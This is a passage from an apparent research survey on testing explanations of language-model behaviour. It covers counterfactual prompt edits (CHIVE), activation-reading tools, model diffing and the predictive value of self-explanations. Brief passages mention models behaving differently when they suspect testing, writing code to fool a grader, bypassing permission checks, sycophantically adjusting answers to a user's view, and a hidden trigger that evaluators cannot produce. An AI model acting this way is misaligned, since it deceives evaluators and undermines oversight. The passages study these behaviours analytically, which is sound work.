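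An investigating agent then questioned 163 of these models, with and without internal tools. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find. Testing alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. Damage from training had inconsistent effects. The agent learned more about the racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias from models that had kept more of their chat quality. No simple correction can therefore turn a success rate on models with planted behaviours into an estimate for ordinary models.

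## Investigating behaviour that was not planted

Zhong and colleagues knew which rules they had planted, so they could check explanations against them. When an ordinary chatbot makes an odd mistake, the cause isn't known in advance, but researchers can still test an explanation by checking its predictions. If a certain word in the prompt caused the mistake, replacing that word should usually prevent it.

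*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic procedure based on this idea, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, then makes counterfactual edits to the prompt to find the cause. About 91 per cent of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rest came from public data sets in which the model has special instructions or tools.

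### The four steps

1. Sample. CHIVE gives the target model thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30 per cent of the responses. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a single response shows the behaviour.
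3. Investigate. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. Verify. A judge reads the record of the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10. For the main evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations with an average score of at least 8.

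The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout, so the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour after seeing the results. The judge is less independent because it is another run of the model that investigated. A full investigation costs about two dollars.

CHIVE found varied causes. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Another model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning referred to the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

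### A misread function

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the function multiplies that number by 10 and rounds down, which gives a whole number from 0 to 9. It then adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of error.

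The investigator suspected the names. Someone who sees `max` and `min` expects the result to lie between them, although here `max` is only a multiplier. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. It also tried other edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
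| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename both, to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Rename both, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename both, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what `max` and `min` do | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

These results support a more precise explanation than the first edit alone. Replacing either name removes most of the error, so the error depends mainly on having both, much as lender A requires both strengths. The names `upper` and `lower`, which also suggest limits, still produce the error more than half the time. The rest of the script makes no clear difference.

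This is close to what Woodward requires of a causal explanation, because it relates a range of possible names to different error rates. It does not describe how the names affect Gemma's calculations or how training produced this behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test.

### Measured outcomes and written explanations

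Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the outcomes as ground truth. They expect many of the explanations, which a language model writes, to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. The outcomes come from running the target model again. A less capable investigator might choose less interesting edits, but the measured rates would be just as valid.

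The report on `randomNum` shows why this caution is sensible. According to the report, Gemma correctly identifies the range about 97 per cent of the time when the names are `a` and `b`. But under the yes-or-no question used, a response that never mentions the range also counts as free of the error, so the measurement shows that the error nearly disappeared, not how often Gemma gave the right range. The report also lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug to stay helpful, although asking it to look for bugs halved the error rate.

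To test predictions, Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and they excluded everything in between. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The explanatory comment changed it by 13 points, so the claim about it is false. The request to look for bugs changed it by 43 points, so it is excluded.

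The wide gap reduces the effect of chance on the labels. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses will still have a standard deviation of about 13 points. A difference of 50 points is almost four times that, so chance alone will very rarely produce a true label. False labels are less reliable, because an edit that really lowered the rate from 87 to 57 per cent would appear to move it by 15 points or less in roughly one run in ten.

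Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with a vague cause, claims whose result did not recur when another agent repeated the edit, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. For Gemma, these steps reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

The filter for vague causes removed the most claims, between one third and two thirds depending on the target model. The investigator had offered an explanation for each of these behaviours, but a language model judged the causes too vague for a fair test. The filter was meant to exclude cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes in wording. These removals are some evidence of how often ordinary behaviour has a short explanation, which experiments with planted rules cannot show.

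### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to measure how much internal tools help in investigating behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave a predicting agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and one claim, and it estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations.

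AuditBench had also tried two of the tools, an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder. The third was a natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In it, one language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

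Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the experiment with two other predicting agents:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
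| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No agent did better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. The tools also did not help when the target model was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on the unfiltered claims for Gemma. More calls to the tools did not help. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

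The agents did use the tools' output. In one successful case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The claim was that Gemma would give the same explanation if the fragment appeared on its own. Every description from the natural-language autoencoder repeated the phrase about optimisation, and none mentioned the surrounding code. The agent concluded that Gemma had memorised the association, and rightly raised its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.25 to 0.72.

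In another case the autoencoder misled the agent. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

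Karvonen and colleagues looked for a general reason in the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder. For 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour, they used a language model to check whether any output contained a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They found such a statement for only three claims, or 0.6 per cent. When they checked the descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of only those the agent had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2 per cent.

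Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of the claims whose edit mattered and 30 per cent of those whose edit did not. But adding them to the prediction from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but not whether one caused the other.

This may explain why such tools have done better on some models with planted behaviour. In those models, an investigator can look for a concept that appears in the activations but not in the conversation, such as a secret word. In a case like `randomNum`, the cause is visible, but so are many other details, and it is hard to tell which of them matters.

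### Limits of the comparison

The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions on the model's internals because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. They also did not test any tool that traces circuits or examines weights. The result is therefore evidence about three tools that read activations, not about internal analysis as a whole. The comparison included nothing like relevance patching, the most useful internal tool in Pando.

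The comparison also cannot show that tests explain behaviour better than internal analysis does, because the tests supplied the right answers. Anyone who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its result, but Karvonen and colleagues defend the comparison as a substitute for cases where nobody can check the answer. They argue that a tool's failure on simple questions with known answers is a bad sign for harder ones. This is reasonable, although some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how much a perfect tool could have added.

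Every behaviour in the comparison also had a cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal. In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its co-authors calls the comparison a fair test and its result a reason to think less of the tools, but says it did not test the strongest case for them. That case involves behaviour that is hard to investigate from outside. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario that gives the model a chance to do serious harm and still looks real.

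Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. The system cards also often describe what a model believed, but not what an edit would do.

But such a description usually implies something about what the model would do in other circumstances. If a tool indicates that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check, the finding is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence" for now. They add that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have concluded from the conversation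 alone, so it is unclear what the tools added.

A model's internals may still contain useful information that these three tools miss. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer questions about its own conduct detected misbehaviour better than an activation oracle or an outside model reading the conversation.

### Whether internal tools are needed to suggest hypotheses

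Defenders of internal tools often recommend them as a source of ideas that other methods can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka" in the prompt, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply.

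This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They got the idea from the tool, ruled out a simpler explanation with a counterfactual edit, and later confirmed their suspicion by searching the training data and finding such examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model could have thought of the same explanation without the tool. They wrote descriptions of four behaviours from the autoencoder paper, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times per model. These are the numbers of attempts in which the published explanation came first, or was among the first three:

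| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Switching between right and wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten for every behaviour. An investigator could therefore have shortlisted all of these explanations without looking inside the model.

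However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have affected the details they included. Earlier research had also found the same kind of planning as in the rhyming example in Claude Haiku 3.5, and the models may have learned about it in training. A short list still leaves the investigator to work out which hypothesis is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect this to be the harder part, since they think a leading model can nearly always find an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. The investigator can test every guess if each one leads to a quick edit, but a tool that shortens the list could save a lot of work when the guesses concern training data that only the developer can search.

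An investigator who starts with a known odd behaviour also has an advantage over one who does not know where to look. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in open models, including another unprompted switch to Russian, but does not establish their causes.

### Searching existing text for differences

CheckList requires testers to state a hypothesis before they write a test. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, describe a method for finding hypotheses to test. It compares two language models on text that people have already written, and looks for kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other:

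1. For every word in the text, the method records 768 numbers that represent the word in its context, along with the probability that each model gave to the word.
2. It trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists of 770 numbers, giving extra weight to the two probabilities. Each of the autoencoder's features then tends to group words that are similar in use and in how well the two models predict them.
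3. It keeps a feature if the median difference between the models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's.
4. A language model writes a description of each group, and the researchers correct or discard the bad ones.

The 768 numbers come from a separate model, so the method needs the two target models' probabilities but not their internals. Tjuatja and Neubig applied it to about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources.

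Some of the differences would be hard to guess from overall scores. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse than the original at predicting the text overall, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two. The 17 included the word "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were" and the exclamation mark after an emotional statement.

Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether such differences appear when models write freely. They chose eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", and predicted which of two 13B models would produce each one more often. Six of the eight predictions were correct in a sample of 500 texts from each model.

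These groups of words are a starting point for explanation, because BehaviorBox does not edit the text and so cannot show which part of the context causes a difference. To follow up the finding about "were", a tester could change "if you were" to "when you were" and compare the models' probabilities again. The descriptions can also miss what separates the models. One group from the comparison of Llama 2 7B with the 13B version was described as "Descriptions of landscape features and human interactions with natural and cultivated environments". After the researchers removed the words that did not fit this description, the median difference in probability was only 0.003. Different random starting points for the autoencoder also produce partly different groups.

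Other researchers have compared two ways of finding differences between the models' responses. In one, a language model reads pairs of responses, lists the differences and groups the common ones. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the responses, and a sparse autoencoder attached to the reader shows which concepts appear more often in one set of responses than in the other. Neither uses the target models' internals.

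Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that the autoencoder revealed larger differences than a language model did, at between half and one eighth of the cost. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model approach in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and found the two about equally good. They also criticised the earlier measure for combining how often a difference appears with how reliably it identifies the right model. A difference that appears in 20 per cent of response pairs and always identifies the right model gets the same score as one that appears in every pair but is right only 60 per cent of the time.

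The two approaches tend to describe the same change at different levels. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9 per cent of its responses, compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version. The language model's description was that the preview organised information in tables. The autoencoder detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The first description is easier to turn into a new test.

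Both approaches missed the main behaviour of a version of Gemma that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. Both detected shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect of the training, but not the assumption itself, which the model never stated in its responses to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. They also suggest choosing prompts more likely to bring out such behaviour, although the assumption appeared only rarely and inconsistently even on suitable prompts.

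## Whether explanations help anyone predict new test results

Karvonen and colleagues measured whether tools that read activations help an agent predict the effect of an edit. Other researchers have used the same kind of test to measure the counterfactual simulatability of written explanations, usually ones the target model gives for its own answers. A person or another model reads the explanation and makes the prediction.

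### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, devised a version of this procedure that uses generated tests:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes six or ten related questions that the explanation might help to answer.
3. People decide which answer the explanation implies for each new question, using common sense to fill any gaps. They set aside questions for which it implies nothing.
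4. The target model answers the remaining questions.

Let $C$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer that a reader infers for question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the target model's answer. Precision is the share of questions on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=M(x')].$$

Generality measures how varied the questions are. If $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions, from 0 to 1,

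$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'').$$

Suppose a model's output states that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and the new questions are whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. A reader infers "yes" for the three birds and nothing about bats. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, one of the reader's three inferences is correct, so precision is 1/3. If similarity is measured as the share of content words that two questions have in common, each pair shares one word ("fly") out of three, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

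An explanation can be true and still have low precision. GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find there.

In 2023, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on questions with two possible answers. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially better than an explanation written afterwards, and precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. These models are now far out of date, but one check is still useful. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so precision can be used to detect a bad explanation.

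A yes-or-no answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split explanations into small units, such as "include the key event" or "include quotations". For changed inputs to which every unit applied, they defined precision as the share of units that appeared in the new output.

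GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its news summaries had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for its medical suggestions. The medical explanations also had about half the generality, because each depended on one patient's symptoms. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the measure works better for tasks that need a skill than for tasks that need knowledge. The medical figures are less certain because the language model that split up the explanations was 57 per cent accurate on the medical ones, compared with 96 per cent on the news ones.

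### The gain from an explanation

Precision alone does not show how much an explanation contributes, because people can predict some results without one. Most people would expect a news summary to include the key event, and a model to say that sparrows can fly.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made with and without explanations. GPT-4 estimated how likely a small language model was to answer "yes" to questions about subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. It always saw the small model's answers to ten similar questions. In some runs it also saw explanations of those ten answers, which were either the model's own reasons, similar questions with a different answer, or scores from one of two attribution methods. Averaged over 12 topics, GPT-4 predicted no better with any of these explanations than with the ten answers alone. It did predict better when the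 researchers gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so it could use good explanations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained a better result with 18 newer models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about records in seven data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and explained their answers. The changed question was usually about another real record that differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the answers to 7,000 such questions, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are their accuracies without and with it, the normalised gain is

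$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. That is 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 per cent of what was possible.

Part of this gain came from correcting a habit of the observers, which expected changes to matter more often than they did:

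| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Wrongly expected a change, without | Wrongly expected a change, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

(The last two columns cover questions on which the target model's answer stayed the same.)

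Any sensible explanation of the original answer might correct this habit, whether or not it came from the target model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent, so about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on the target model explaining itself. The remainder was statistically significant in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

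Some explanations were misleading. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, depending on the target model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation, although some observers might have been wrong without it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. On these dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made the observers' predictions worse overall.

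### People become more confident than accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. The participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a changed question, and then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation in front of them. Language models wrote some of the changed questions freely, and the others followed set patterns. These are the percentages of correct predictions, from 100 for each type:

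| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Freely, by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Freely, by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Reversing an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Adding context | 76 | 82 |
| Replacing a term with a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Changing a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |

Overall accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

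The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but could mislead when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Two language models took the same test on a larger set of questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from the models answering more often, because Hong and Roth also recorded how often they made a guess at all. On questions with added context, the weaker model was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance. The models' predictions matched people's on only about 60 per cent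 of the questions both answered, so the models' gains are a poor guide to how much explanations help people.

### Attributions in words and written reasoning

Feature attributions can be tested in the same way if they are put into words. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June, Hong and Roth (2026) compared attributions with explanations that the target models wrote. The target models were three small open models, which answered questions about short passages. For the attributions, the researchers altered parts of each passage to find which ones most affected the answer, then used a template to describe the result, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. GPT-5 mini then predicted the target model's answer to another question about the same passage.

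These are the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
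| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Sentence-level attributions were more useful than the model's own after-the-fact explanations, while word-level attributions were useless. More fluent wording did not help. An attribution's usefulness to a reader therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts it scores, as well as on whether the scores are right.

The large gains from written reasoning are harder to interpret, because the reasoning also contains facts about the passage. In one case, the changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without help, GPT-5 mini predicted that the target model would give a date. After seeing the target model's reasoning, which stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the target model would give no answer. A careful reader could have noticed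 the missing office from the passage alone, without learning anything about the target model.

Hong and Roth estimated how much such facts matter by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information useful for predicting any of the models.

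### Testing the stated reasons directly

The researchers can also test an explanation's claims without an observer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight models, counting four settings of GPT-5.4 separately, to name the three factors that most influenced each decision. They then ran two kinds of counterfactual edit, three times each:

- A factor's necessity score is the proportion of runs in which the decision changes when only that factor changes.
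- Its sufficiency score is the proportion of runs in which the decision stays the same when the tester keeps that factor and removes the others.

For an applicant with both strengths, income has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 at lender A, and the reverse at lender B. A model's explanation that income was its main reason could therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

In one task, the models matched clients described by 18 facts with financial advisers. In 57.6 per cent of responses, a factor that the model had not named scored higher for necessity than the weakest of the three it had named. For sufficiency, the figure was 58.1 per cent. In the other task, the models rated the risk of prompts with three or four risky elements, and the figures were 25.8 per cent for necessity and 8.9 per cent for sufficiency. The models most often cited attempts to get round a chatbot's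 safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

The adviser figures make the explanations look worse than they are. These figures compare the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and with only three runs per factor, some unnamed factors will score highly by luck. The three named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly higher than the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed factors. Still, someone checking these decisions could not assume that the three named factors were the most important.

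### Training models to be predictable

If developers can measure how predictable an explanation makes a model, they can train the model to score well on that measure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded written reasoning that let a second model predict the target model's answer to a changed question. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the target model rewrote it, and the researchers trained the target model on the successful rewrites.

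In one setting, they added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed question left it out. The observer had to work out whether the hint had determined the answer. With the hints used in training, this happened about 35 per cent of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions, so an observer who always said "no" would be right 65 per cent of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore used

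$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the observer identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. Always saying "no" gives a recall of 0, and so a G-mean of 0.

Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms on less than 3 per cent of the other answers. Trained models can still follow hints. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, one trained model reasoned that it was, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's preferred answer.

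On general questions written by a language model, training raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. In two of the four data sets, the answers had become easier to predict and the reasoning contributed nothing extra. In the other two, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 in one and 3 in the other. Training on hints did not improve results on general questions, nor did training on general questions improve results on hints. In another model, training on hints raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against one. The models had mainly learned to report a kind of influence that the researchers already knew how to test for.

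### Why the results differ

The way researchers generate the changed questions affects how much an explanation can help. A hint is a single added influence, and the observer usually cannot tell whether it mattered unless the target model's explanation cites it. Answers to general questions may depend on many things that an explanation leaves out. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the observer also needs to know the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions by using records similar to the one explained, and they found that the normalised gain shrank as the records became less similar. Their figure of 11 to 37 per cent therefore applies to cases close to the one explained.

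A second reason is how well the observer can predict without help. Qwen3-32B started at 65.0 per cent and made 34 per cent of the possible improvement, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 79.4 per cent and made 23 per cent. Today's best models would probably start higher, so an explanation that helped the observers in these studies might not help them much. But people in Hong and Roth's January study gained less than either model, even though they did not start near the maximum, so a low starting point does not guarantee a large gain.

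Explanations can also reveal the answer. An observer who reads "so the answer is yes" can repeat it without understanding anything, so Chen and colleagues asked about new questions instead of the one explained. That precaution works less well when both questions concern the same passage, as in Hong and Roth's June study, which probably explains why written reasoning did so well there. Mayne and colleagues found written reasoning less useful than the shorter explanations that models give to users, but their questions concerned different patients or employees, so facts about one record did not answer a question about the next.

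### Prediction and understanding

An observer can predict a model's behaviour without understanding the model. Mills and colleagues point out that a copy of the model's weights would predict its behaviour perfectly but give the observer hardly any understanding.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a more practical objection in response to *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a post that discusses judging developers by how well they predict their models' outputs. He doubts that success at predicting ordinary behaviour would carry over to the behaviour people most want to rule out, which they may be unable to test. A model might, for example, misbehave only when a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Evaluators cannot write that prompt, so they cannot check predictions about it. Predicting well on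 average across other prompts would not show that they understood this part of the model.

This is the same problem Santos-Grueiro raises about models, applied to explanations. Hubinger would prefer to evaluate both a model's behaviour and whether its developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why, but finds it very unclear how anyone could prove such understanding.

Despite this objection, prediction tests are still useful because a failed prediction can refute an explanation. Mills and colleagues argue that a completely faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, allow accurate predictions. Accurate prediction is therefore necessary for such an explanation, even if it is not sufficient. For example, GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures failed when the men and women changed places, and this could be seen without looking inside the model.

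One failed prediction is not always conclusive evidence against an explanation. The observer may have drawn the wrong inference, or the target model's answers may rest on an unusual assumption. If its explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but it does not classify pigs as omnivores, it can consistently answer that pigs cannot use them. The model's answer may also vary by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation instead of relying on single runs, and notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse.

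Chance does not explain most of the failed predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study. The researchers calculated that an observer who always knew the target model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for the real observers.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes measuring how well evaluators can predict the results of some tests after seeing the results of others. Poor predictions would be a reason to investigate the model further before trusting its results in wider use. Good predictions would justify more trust in situations like those tested, but the model might still behave differently in response to a trigger that no evaluator can produce.

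## Combining tests, attribution and internal analysis

Researchers can use attribution to decide which tests to run, or use tests to check a hypothesis about a model's internals. They can also collect several explanations of the same output and compare or average them. Comparing explanations takes the least effort, but the results are easy to misread, since two methods may agree only because they rely on the same evidence.

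### Using attribution to choose tests

A generator that changes inputs at random wastes many tests on parts the target model ignores. DETECT reduces this waste by using gradients to choose which features of a face to edit. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *XMutant*, apply a similar idea to film reviews, handwritten digits and simulated roads. Their program starts with an input that the target model handles correctly, then works in a loop:

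1. It divides the input into meaningful parts. These are the words of a review, the points that define the curves of a digit, or the points that define the course of a road.
2. It runs an attribution method on the target model's output.
3. It picks a part at random, favouring parts with high scores.
4. It changes that part slightly. For example, it replaces a word with a synonym, or moves a point on a digit towards the centre of the high-scoring area around it.
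5. It turns the result back into a text, image or road and runs the target model. If the model fails, the program saves the input. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the altered input.

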